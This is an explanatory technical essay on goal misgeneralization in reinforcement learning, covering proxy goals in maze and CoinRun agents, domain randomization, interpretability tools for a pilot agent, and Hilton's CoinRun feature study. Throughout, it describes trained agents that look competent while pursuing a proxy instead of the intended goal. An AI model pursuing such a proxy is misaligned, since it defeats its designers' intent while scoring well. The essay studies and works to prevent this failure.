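# From a feature inside a trained agent to an environment factor to randomize

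## Proxy goals, randomized training and the inspection of a pilot agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot workshop, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its internal weights so that rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. A designer chooses the reward to express an intended goal, but an agent can collect nearly all of that reward by pursuing something that merely correlates with that goal in training. Its scores will look fine until it encounters a situation where the two no longer coincide. One proposed remedy is to train a pilot version of the agent, look inside its network for the substitute goal, and vary the matching part of the environment before the full training run. The difficult step is using a pattern of activity in the network to identify which simulator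 setting to vary.

### Actors, critics and proxies

Many agents have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses an action for each observation, following a rule called the agent's policy. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the algorithm makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turns out worse. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) notes that in its game-playing agents, whose actor and critic were two output heads on one network, the actor can still settle on actions that the critic rates poorly. Finding a feature that drives the critic is therefore not enough to show what the actor pursues.

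Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. A proxy is something that goes along with the intended goal in training and that the learner may pursue in its place. For example, a dog might get a treat for every newspaper it brings in, and the carrier always drops the paper at the garden gate. Running to the gate and picking up whatever lies there earns as many treats as looking for the paper. One morning the paper lands on the lawn, and the dog runs past it to the gate and brings back a twig. The dog can still fetch and find its way around the garden, but it is pursuing the gate, which is a proxy for the paper. A dog that got lost in a new garden would show a loss of capability instead.

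Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained networks. They trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the corner. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was placed elsewhere, and mostly ignored the coin. A proxy can also be an object rather than a place. In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

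Their formal definition requires that reward in the new conditions be low and that the agent's path $\tau$ be more probable under a mixture of goal-seeking agents than under a mixture of arbitrary policies, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the real goal, either because the proxies depend on simpler features or because they yield reward more often along the way.

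The problem also occurs outside mazes. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes a Pong agent with a perfect training score that moves the wrong way and misses the ball when the opponent's paddle is hidden. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), the agents are language models that can choose among tools. Their factual training questions usually needed a web search and also contained a pair of empty answer tags. When the experimenters added the same tags to a math question, the agent called the search tool instead of the Python interpreter that the question required.

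Training may not correct such a habit if the habit lowers reward too little. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this. A level is one instance of the environment, and a distinguishing level is one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the goal earn different rewards. Let a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels be distinguishing, and scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses no reward on the other levels and at most 1 on a distinguishing level, so its average shortfall is at most $\alpha$. In practice, training stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable average reward. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the proxy-pursuing policy is within that margin, so training can end with it. The theorem shows only that misgeneralization can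 happen. Whether it does depends on which solutions the network and the training algorithm tend to produce.

### What randomization varies and what it leaves fixed

The carrier could fix the dog's problem by throwing the paper somewhere different each day. In a simulator, the cheese's location is an environment factor, meaning any property of the environment that varies or could vary. A parameter is a setting in the environment's code that changes a factor, though some factors have no parameter.

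Domain randomization means drawing new random values for chosen parameters throughout training. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a vision network to locate objects on a real table, using only simulated images for training. For each image they randomized the number and shape of distracting objects, the position and texture of everything on the table, the camera's position, angle and field of view, the lights, and the image noise. The textures were deliberately unrealistic. The researchers kept the table's height fixed because a single uncalibrated camera gave too little information to recover it. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average.

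Procedural generation goes further by having an algorithm build each level. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presents sixteen games in which the generator sets the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

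Neither technique affects a proxy goal unless the right factor varies. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes a CoinRun agent that encountered roughly two million distinct levels, each once. The game's single coin was always at the end of the level, so all those levels together gave the agent no more information than one level would have about whether to seek the coin or the end.

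The factor must also vary often enough and widely enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in three grid mazes from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given ordinary randomized training misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third, while 2% had been enough in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese anywhere within a region of the upper right corner and gradually enlarged that region. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

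Randomizing everything can make a policy worse. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a policy trained across widely different dynamics may behave conservatively even on the standard robot, and implausible combinations of parameters can teach it the wrong invariances. *Physical AI* (2026) also associates overly broad randomization ranges with cautious policies that still fail in deployment.

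Some factors also matter much more than others. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), success fell below 70% when the experimenters stopped randomizing either soil or obstacle properties, and to about 80% when they stopped randomizing the camera. Randomizing only factors with little bearing on the task, such as the obstacle's starting position, did far worse than the full scheme. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that table height and camera position mattered more than background, lighting and clutter. Tobin and colleagues had held table height fixed, for good reasons in their own task. These experiments measure how well a policy transfers to another simulator or to the real world, which is a broader problem than proxy goals, but they give a fair idea of how much the choice of factor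 matters.

Choosing which environment factor to randomize is hard because designers can't reliably foresee which proxy an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach an object of a given color and shape, then offered them 276 pairings of objects. Shape usually guided the choice more than color. In an earlier experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It followed color, taking the gem 89% of the time. A designer who relied on either result would have predicted the wrong proxy in the other maze. Brown and Young's method predicts such preferences well from the training history, but so far only in toy mazes where the candidate features are known beforehand.

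It is possible to avoid naming the proxy altogether. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that favor training levels with high regret, the gap between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward the current policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level and $V$ is the expected reward. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so regret-based methods select such levels more often. When 1% of levels in the cheese-in-the-corner maze were distinguishing levels, all the regret-based methods led to the right goal, while ordinary randomization failed. These methods cannot select levels that never occur, so when there were no distinguishing levels at the start, the approach worked only if the algorithm could edit levels in ways that created some. Somebody still has to suspect that the cheese's position matters and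 make sure that the generator can move it.

### Looking inside a pilot agent

The idea of using knowledge about proxies to choose variations goes back at least to jbkjr and Langosco, who asked which proxies agents are most likely to learn and remarked that a better understanding "could inform the choice of an adequate perturbation set over environments". The 2022 paper from the same group makes the same point. Both texts concern proxies in general, while the pilot-agent proposal applies the idea to one case at a time. Researchers first train a pilot agent with little compute, then inspect it and use what they find to design the environment for the full run.

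A pilot can take little compute. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that a standard run on one of their games takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, and a run at the easy setting about three. But a pilot is useful only if it learns the same proxy as the agent that follows. Langosco and colleagues found the same misdirected behavior across several random restarts, which suggests that this can happen. Brown and Young found that goals from an early training stage persist into later ones, and that swapping two stages can change the final preferences considerably. A pilot that skips a stage of the full run may therefore be misleading.

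An inspector looks for internal features. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activations (the numbers the layer computes for a given input), whose strength varies with some property of the input or of the agent's upcoming action. Three methods are commonly used to find features, and each leaves the inspector with different work to do.

Feature visualization produces images that show what a feature responds to. One version starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the feature responds as strongly as possible; another collects the recorded frames on which it responded most. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) traces the modern work to Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2014 visualized an image classifier and found edge detectors in its early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. A person or a program has to label the feature from its images. Suppose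 that every image for some feature of the mouse shows cheese in a corner. The label could be "cheese", "corner" or "cheese in a corner", and no one can tell which is right from the pilot's own training levels, because the cheese there is always in the corner.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property chosen in advance from a network's activations. In its simplest form it computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The researcher chooses the property and supplies the correct answers, which a simulator can often provide, so the probe is already labeled. But the researcher has to think of the property first, and one who never considers corners won't train a probe for them. A probe's success also shows only that the information is present in the network, and Barez and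 colleagues urge caution about what to conclude from that.

A sparse autoencoder needs no guess. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain the need for it by superposition: a layer represents more quantities than it has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes several of them. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $m > d$ directions $u_i$, the encoder computes how strongly each direction is on:

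$$a_i(x) = \gamma_i \,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\gamma_i$ is a positive scale. The decoder rebuilds the vector from the directions that are on:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\,u_i$$

Training adjusts both to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)$$

The left-hand term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalizes activity, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer directions on at once.

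A sparse autoencoder is fitted without labels, so it can reveal a property that nobody thought of, but it also leaves the inspector with many unnamed directions, some of them irrelevant to behavior. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses the irrelevance by adding a loss term that rewards directions from which the agent's action scores can be predicted. A direction is also a poor guide to any environment factor if it responds only to a single recorded scene. Ahmed and colleagues cite work by Swann and colleagues on two vision-language-action policies, which are robot controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most directions found in that work responded only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes, and at most one in ten counted as general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the way the autoencoder was fitted, and they report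 many general directions with a different procedure.

None of the three methods shows whether a feature affects what the agent does. Attribution is a way to check this that takes little compute. It calculates how much each input region or internal feature contributed to an output. The simplest version takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. A saliency map displays these gradients over the image. It shows which parts of the image influence the output, but not which property of those parts is responsible. A bright patch over the corner of the maze may reflect the cheese, the walls or the position itself.

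### From the feature to a retrained agent

Applied to the mouse, the whole procedure would run as follows.

1. Find a feature. Train the pilot with the cheese in its usual corner, and look for a feature that is strong as the mouse heads for its target and that contributes to the actor's output.
2. Name it, say "upper right corner".
3. Match the name to a parameter. The code has no setting for where the corner is. It has one for where the cheese lies, and moving the cheese separates the two.
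4. Randomize that parameter, over a wide enough range and in enough of the levels.
5. Retrain: a fresh agent goes through the full run on the new levels.
6. Test the result on distinguishing levels, where a mouse that still heads for the corner earns less.

An early mistake may not show until the end. For example, if the label at step 2 is wrongly "cheese", the inspector will conclude that the pilot has the right goal and change nothing.

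As of December 2026, no published study appears to have taken a neural-network agent through all six steps, though several cover some of them. The closest in outline is Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train a small driving robot in simulation, freeze it as a "teacher", and compute an attribution map $A$, scaled from 0 to 1, for each camera image. They then train a new "student" on images whose colors, textures and lighting are altered in proportion to $1 - A$. On an unseen simulated map, the student's average lane-following distance was 10.72, compared with 9.09 with conventional randomization and 4.04 without randomization.

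So a first agent's internals can help train a second. But the method doesn't identify any features, and it protects whatever the teacher relies on. If the teacher relied on a proxy, the proxy would be in the undisturbed part of the image, and an extra penalty would discourage the student from attending to other parts. Finding proxies requires disturbing what the pilot relies on and checking whether the reward still supports relying on it.

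In *ReCCoVER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) take a trained agent at an important moment, force one feature to an unusual value, and compare the agent's performance with that of policies trained on other subsets of features. If one of those policies does much better, they conclude that the agent was relying on a spurious correlation, and they recommend that policy's subset of features for that kind of situation. They tested this on a taxi task and a traffic grid in which every feature was already named and could be set directly, so they never had to match a feature inside the network to a factor in the environment. They also warn that an agent may fail because the change made the task impossible, for instance by putting the goal out of reach.

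*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sparse-autoencoder features to track the training of language-model agents, but not to change their environment, and leaves using the features to intervene in a live training run to future work. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) starts with randomized training, then examines the resulting robot controllers and finds their representations more robust but also more entangled. If this holds generally, a pilot agent trained before any randomization may be easier to interpret.

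A case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) examines an agent whose policy is a decision tree. In the training grid, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but reading the tree showed that it had not learned to seek the goal. The researchers then built test levels in which the positions of the goal and lava varied. The observed quantities that a decision tree checks can be read directly from it, whereas with a neural network, someone first has to work out what a feature represents and which environment setting, if any, would change it.

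## What it takes for an environment parameter to match an internal feature

The agent's network receives only the images that the simulator draws, so changing a parameter can alter an internal feature only if it alters what happens in the level and, through that, the image. Even then, the change may be useless for training, because a feature can respond strongly to something that doesn't affect the reward.

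### From a setting to an activation

Researchers commonly describe a collection of levels as a contextual Markov decision process. In the version in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), every level has a context, which may be a random seed, an ID or a list of parameter values. The context stays the same for a whole episode (one attempt at a level) and can affect the starting situation, the physics, the reward and what the agent sees.

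For matching, it helps to separate the values someone can choose from those left to chance. Let $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ be the settable parameters and $z$ the seed. A generator $g$ turns them into a level:

$$\theta = g(c, z)$$

At step $t$ the game is in a state $s_t$, which includes the position of every object, and the agent receives the observation

$$o_t = \phi(s_t, \theta)$$

The strength of the feature is then

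$$f(o_t) = u \cdot h(o_t)$$

where $h(o_t)$ is the activation vector of the layer under study and $u$ is the feature's direction in it. For a single neuron, $u$ picks out one coordinate. In a network with memory, the feature also depends on earlier observations. The game-playing agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had no memory and received one frame at a time, so any feature in them is a function of a single image.

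The state $s_t$ depends on the agent's earlier actions as well as on the level. If moving the coin changes a feature's average strength over an episode, the feature may respond to the coin, or the agent may have taken another route and passed more enemies. A cleaner comparison uses matched frames that have the same seed and agent position and differ only in where the coin is.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, make such changes in the game's state, and the game then renders the image. Many saliency methods instead alter the pixels directly, which can produce images the game would never render, and a network's response to those may mean little. The paper uses ToyBox, a set of Atari games with fully adjustable settings, to edit the state.

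### Four conditions

A parameter is a useful match for a feature that reflects a proxy if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone can set it, while leaving the seed and the other parameters alone.
2. Setting it moves the feature, at least on the frames where the agent reaches the goal.
3. The task stays solvable, and the reward still means what it meant before.
4. Pursuing the proxy and pursuing the goal now earn different rewards.

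The qualification about frames matters for proxies such as the mouse's corner. Moving the cheese has no effect on how a corner feature responds when the mouse is in the corner. What changes is the feature's strength at the moment the mouse reaches the cheese. In the original levels it was always high at that moment, and now it is usually low. If $o^*$ is the frame on which the agent reaches the goal, the condition is that

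$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_z[f(o^*) \mid c_i = a] - \mathbb{E}_z[f(o^*) \mid c_i = b]$$

should be clearly different from zero for some pair of values $a$ and $b$. A pilot that ignores the cheese will rarely supply such frames on its own, but an inspector can put the mouse next to the cheese and record the activations.

A change to the environment can make the task unsolvable without anyone noticing. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the generator makes each square a wall with 25% probability and doesn't check that a path to the cheese exists. If the cheese is walled off, every policy gets zero reward, so training on that level doesn't teach the agent to prefer cheese to corners.

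Levels can each be solvable without any single policy being optimal in all of them. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) proposes that one policy should be optimal in every training and test level. Random textures in CoinRun satisfy this principle because they don't change the best action. Hidden changes to gravity or friction often violate it. For example, if a simulated robot observes only its joint positions and velocities, it can't tell low gravity from high at a single moment. The best actions differ, so a policy without memory has to compromise. Giving the policy the gravity value, or a memory that lets it infer the value, satisfies the principle again. Moving the coin also satisfies the principle if the coin stays visible. If the coin were invisible as well, running to the end might be as good as any other plan.

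*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) keeps the reward function the same in every context, whereas the 2021 survey lets the context change it. A fixed reward function suits the matching problem better. If moving the coin also added a bonus for reaching the end of the level, an agent that ran to the end would be doing what the designer now rewarded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in levels where proxy and goal diverge, but they warn that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases.

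### The reward gap

To see why moving the feature isn't enough, take CoinRun, where the coin is worth 10 and nothing else earns anything. Suppose a designer moves the coin away from the end in a share $p$ of the levels. An agent that seeks the coin and always reaches it earns 10 per episode. An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end still earns 10 in the unchanged levels. In the others, it touches the coin by accident with probability $b$, so on average it earns

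$$10(1-p) + 10pb$$

The difference between the two agents is the reward gap:

$$10 - \left[10(1-p) + 10pb\right] = 10p(1-b)$$

With illustrative values of $p = 0.02$ and $b = 0.5$, the gap is 0.1 per episode, or 1% of the full score. Langosco and colleagues show how to estimate $b$ for a real game by calculating how often an agent would hit the coin if the coin were invisible to it.

Suppose the designer leaves the coin where it was and recolors it at random in every level. A feature that detects the coin may respond strongly to the original color and hardly at all to others, so the parameter passes the test of moving the feature easily. But the coin-seeker and the agent that runs to the end both earn 10 in every level, so the gap is zero. Recoloring can't teach an agent to seek coins, though it might teach one that already does to recognize more kinds of coin.

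Irpan and Song's principle holds for both changes, since going to the coin is always optimal. Under recoloring, however, running to the end also stays optimal. A useful parameter keeps the intended behavior optimal in every environment and makes the proxy behavior worse in at least one. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) states a similar test in terms of data, where an intervention removes a spurious correlation when relying on it is no longer beneficial.

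A gap can also exist when the feature doesn't change. Suppose an inspector finds a feature for buzzsaws, takes it for the proxy, and decides for an unrelated reason to move the coin. The retrained agent might well improve, even though the feature had nothing to do with it. A gap also can't be calculated from activations alone, because the calculation needs a guess about what the agent would do in the new levels. This is why the feature's label matters so much.

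The gap also sharpens the theorem about rare levels from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which allows for the loss of all reward in those levels. Accidental pickups reduce that loss. On the theorem's scale of 0 to 1, the CoinRun agent that ignores the coin falls short by only $p(1-b)$, so with a training margin of $\varepsilon$, training can end with this agent whenever

$$p(1-b) \le \varepsilon$$

In the example, a margin of 1% is enough. If the coin usually lies in the agent's path anyway, the designer has to move it in more levels, or move it off the usual route, to produce the same pressure.

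### Distinguishing levels, more exactly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define distinguishing levels by comparing optimal policies. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, both written as reward functions, and let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under $R$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the goal:

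$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable reward under the true goal. The definition is deliberately one-sided, since it depends on whether training in the level can penalize the proxy, not on whether a goal-seeking agent would score badly on the proxy.

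The definition requires only "at least one policy", so a particular agent can go unpunished in a distinguishing level. Some policies that are optimal for the proxy may collect the cheese on their way to the corner. The level with the walled-off cheese is non-distinguishing even though the cheese is away from the corner, because all policies do equally badly there. In their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked only whether the cheese was in the corner, which slightly overstates the share of distinguishing levels.

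That share is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment, with $\alpha < \beta$. The worrying case is $\alpha$ near 0 and $\beta$ near 1. When $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, the proxy-pursuing policy in the theorem falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best policy in deployment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization never formally states what counts as low reward. $\beta C$ provides a numerical threshold, although someone still has to choose $C$.

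### Relations between factors

Often the factor to randomize is a relation between two others, and that relation can stay fixed even when each of them varies. Another maze built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues contains a piece of cheese and a dish. The mouse gets its reward from the cheese, and the proxy goal is to go to the dish. In the non-distinguishing levels, the generator picks a random square and puts both objects on it. The mouse can therefore still get the reward by following the dish, even though each object's position varies over the whole maze and a designer who checked them one at a time would find both thoroughly randomized. In the distinguishing levels, the two objects' positions are independent.

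In terms of the parameters, what counts is the joint distribution. Independent placement means

$$p(c_1, c_2) = p(c_1)\,p(c_2)$$

and a generator can have wide distributions for $c_1$ and $c_2$ separately while violating this completely.

The 2021 survey gives a physical example in which training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays fixed at 1. The agent encounters low friction and low gravity, but never together, so it has no way to learn that they can vary independently.

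A relation may also be between amounts. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the keys-and-chests game, training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and most distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. Doubling both numbers would make a level look considerably different but leave keys just as scarce relative to chests. The ratio is the factor that matters, even if the code contains only the two counts.

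Two factors can be correlated because both depend on a third, unobserved one. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not Believing*, use the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on the sun and people's habits, which the car doesn't observe, but brightness doesn't cause traffic. Standard robust training allows for disturbances of similar size in every direction. If the disturbances are small, they never produce heavy traffic at night, and if they are large, the policy becomes overcautious about situations that don't occur.

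Ding and colleagues vary the hidden cause instead. They prove that in some tasks with $T$ steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, a policy trained the standard way earns at least $T/8$ less reward than theirs in the worst case, whatever disturbance size the designer picks. Their method also beat the alternatives on eight driving and manipulation tasks. They assume the hidden cause doesn't affect the reward, so varying it doesn't change what the reward means. They acknowledge that the cause and its effects are hard to identify.

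Breaking a relation can make the task unsolvable. In a platform game, for example, placing coins independently of platforms would leave many coins out of reach. The designer needs a rule that varies where coins appear relative to platforms while keeping them reachable.

### Settings that exist, settings someone could write, and products of behavior

Whether a researcher can set a factor depends partly on the software. Of the 55 environments in the 2021 survey, 21 use generators that let a researcher choose only a seed for at least part of the level. CoinRun and the other games in its suite work this way. CoinRun's generator places the coin but has no setting for its position. A researcher could generate many levels, label them and keep the ones with the desired property, but this works only if the generator sometimes produces such levels, and no seed will put the coin in the middle of a level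 if the code always puts it at the end.

Someone has to write the parameter. Langosco and colleagues changed the source code of the maze game to restrict the cheese to a corner, and a designer can change the code to remove that restriction. Some parameters take more effort to write than others. Among the environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting situation or layout and 29 vary the appearance, but only 19 vary the dynamics. The survey attributes this to engineering, since rearranging objects or changing how they look is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable rules.

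Other quantities come from the agent's own behavior, and no environment setting could represent them directly. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this with a T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must go to the goal of the same color at the far end. It receives a reward of 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take a different path for each color, it no longer needs to, because its location reveals which signal it received. This link between location and color comes from the agent's policy, not the environment.

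The habit does no harm until something pushes the agent off its path. When Suau and colleagues tested the trained agents in a maze with a patch of ice that makes them slip from one path to the other, performance fell sharply. A follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), distinguishes this from ordinary failures of generalization, because the agent can fail when only the route is new, even when the rewards, images and rules are all familiar.

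Ice meets the conditions even though "the agent's location" could never be a parameter. Someone can add ice as a setting, and it changes the location without changing the signal. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the right goal, but one that relies on location will often choose the wrong one. A quantity produced by behavior may therefore have an indirect match, which is a disturbance that separates the quantity from whatever it stands in for.

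### Three hard cases

The coin's position is a good match for a CoinRun feature labeled "near a wall", even though the code can't contain a setting for nearness itself, which depends on where the agent goes. In the original levels, the coin is always beside the end wall, so the feature is strong when the agent reaches the coin. With the coin elsewhere, the feature is often weak when the agent gets to it, and an agent that heads for the wall loses reward.

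The label does not specify whether the agent wants to touch the wall or merely to go right. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues added an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest values to positions touching the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. The passable wall helps to diagnose the agent, but it is of little use for retraining on its own, because as long as the coin is in front of the wall, an agent moving right reaches the coin first and the episode ends. Moving the coin creates a reward gap for either proxy, so the designer can choose the right parameter without knowing which label is correct.

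"Late in the episode" is harder to match. A context is fixed within an episode, so no context value can mean "late". A network without memory can't count steps either, so the feature has to respond to something visible that changes as the episode goes on. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents relied on timers, their own posture or previous actions to track time. If the image contains a timer, a designer can start it at a random value, which changes the feature's activation without changing the task. In CoinRun the more likely cue is distance along the level, and the designer could start the agent halfway along it. But that also changes much else in the scene, which makes it what Atrey and colleagues call a fat-hand intervention, one that unintentionally alters other things that matter.

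Whether such a change creates a reward gap depends on how the agent uses the cue. If the agent only becomes more cautious late in the episode, using the cue may be part of playing well. If it stops looking for the coin after a certain distance, it will lose reward on levels where the coin is farther away. The label "late in the episode" fits both cases, so it gives too little information to choose a parameter.

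The third label, "the coin is beside a wall", describes a relation. Possibly the agent pursues the coin but recognizes it only in its usual surroundings. Moving the coin from one wall to another would vary its position widely but never expose this problem. The comparison below covers this proxy and two others that fit the same training levels. It follows from the definitions and assumes that every level remains solvable and that accidental pickups don't eliminate the gap entirely.

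| Change to the levels | Proxy: the right-hand end | Proxy: the first tall wall | Proxy: a coin beside a wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recolor the coin | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Add a tall wall halfway, leave the coin at the end | No gap | Gap | No gap |
| Put the coin beside a new tall wall halfway | Gap | No gap | No gap |
| Put the coin on open ground | Gap | Gap | Gap |

A designer unsure which of the three proxies the feature reflects should place coins on open ground. If every coin were there, the next agent could exploit that new regularity, so the training levels should also include coins beside walls, with neither arrangement tied to a particular part of the level.

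## The CoinRun agent: a coin detector in an agent that ignores coins

For one CoinRun agent, researchers have published both a list of labeled features and a test of what the agent pursues. In 2020, Jacob Hilton's team found, among other things, a feature in the agent that responds to coins and tends to raise the critic's estimate of success. The following year, jbkjr and Langosco put the same agent into levels where the coin was not at the end. It ran to the end of the level and got the coin only when it happened to bump into it. The two findings are compatible, but someone who knew only about the coin feature would probably have randomized the wrong factor.

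### How Hilton's team found and named the features

The agent played OpenAI's original version of CoinRun, in which the player always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right. A level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 steps. An optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps. At each step the network receives a single image of 64 by 64 pixels. It has no memory, so the game draws two small squares in the top left corner of the image, whose shades show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed.

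After about 2 billion training steps, the agent failed roughly one level in 200. Because the coin is the only reward, the critic in effect estimates the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time. This estimate can be accurate without using information about coins, since the coin is always at the end of the level.

Hilton's team computed attribution for a hidden layer instead of for pixels. The network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and the team used the third because its features were much easier to interpret than those of the others. Let $A(x)$ be that layer's activations for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the critic's estimate. The attribution is

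$$\text{attr}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The integral averages how sensitive the estimate is to each activation as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual values. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each average by the matching activation. The products add up to $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, so they divide the estimate, minus the fixed baseline $F(0)$, among the activations.

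The layer has 32 channels, each of which looks for its own pattern at every position in the image. To get down to a handful of features, the team sampled a few thousand frames and arranged the attributions in a matrix $M$, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates

$$M \approx SD$$

where $S$ and $D$ contain no negative numbers and $D$ has only a few rows. Each row of $D$ is a direction in the layer's activations, and $S$ records how much of each direction is present at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the team split them into positive and negative parts and stacked the two as separate rows. Most of the resulting directions were close to a single channel.

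The team labeled each direction by hand after collecting the patches of recorded frames on which it was strongest, because generating images from noise gave only featureless clouds of color. In one set of 16 directions, found by factorizing the activations themselves, some labels name a single thing, such as "Coin", "Step" and "Long left-facing wall". Others give two alternatives, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" and "Velocity info or left edge of screen", and one is phrased as a question, "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?"

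Even the label "Coin" was incomplete. When the team sorted the examples by their position in the image, they found that the coin feature also responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when it was white, which happens when the agent is running right at full speed. The team's explanation is that a feature can detect unrelated things in different parts of the image, because the speed squares never move and coins never appear in the left half. This second meaning matters to someone looking for proxies, because running right is what this agent turned out to do.

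### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The team checked two of its labels by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction for buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the part of any activation vector that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. Building $P$ into the weights of the next layer makes the agent blind to that feature without any retraining. The team did this once for buzzsaws and once for enemies moving left, then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded which object caused each failure.

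| Agent | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Unedited, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is good evidence for the two labels. Removing the buzzsaw direction made the agent run into buzzsaws about 34 times as often, and other deaths hardly changed. In the third row, the rise in deaths from enemies moving right isn't surprising, since enemies turn around.

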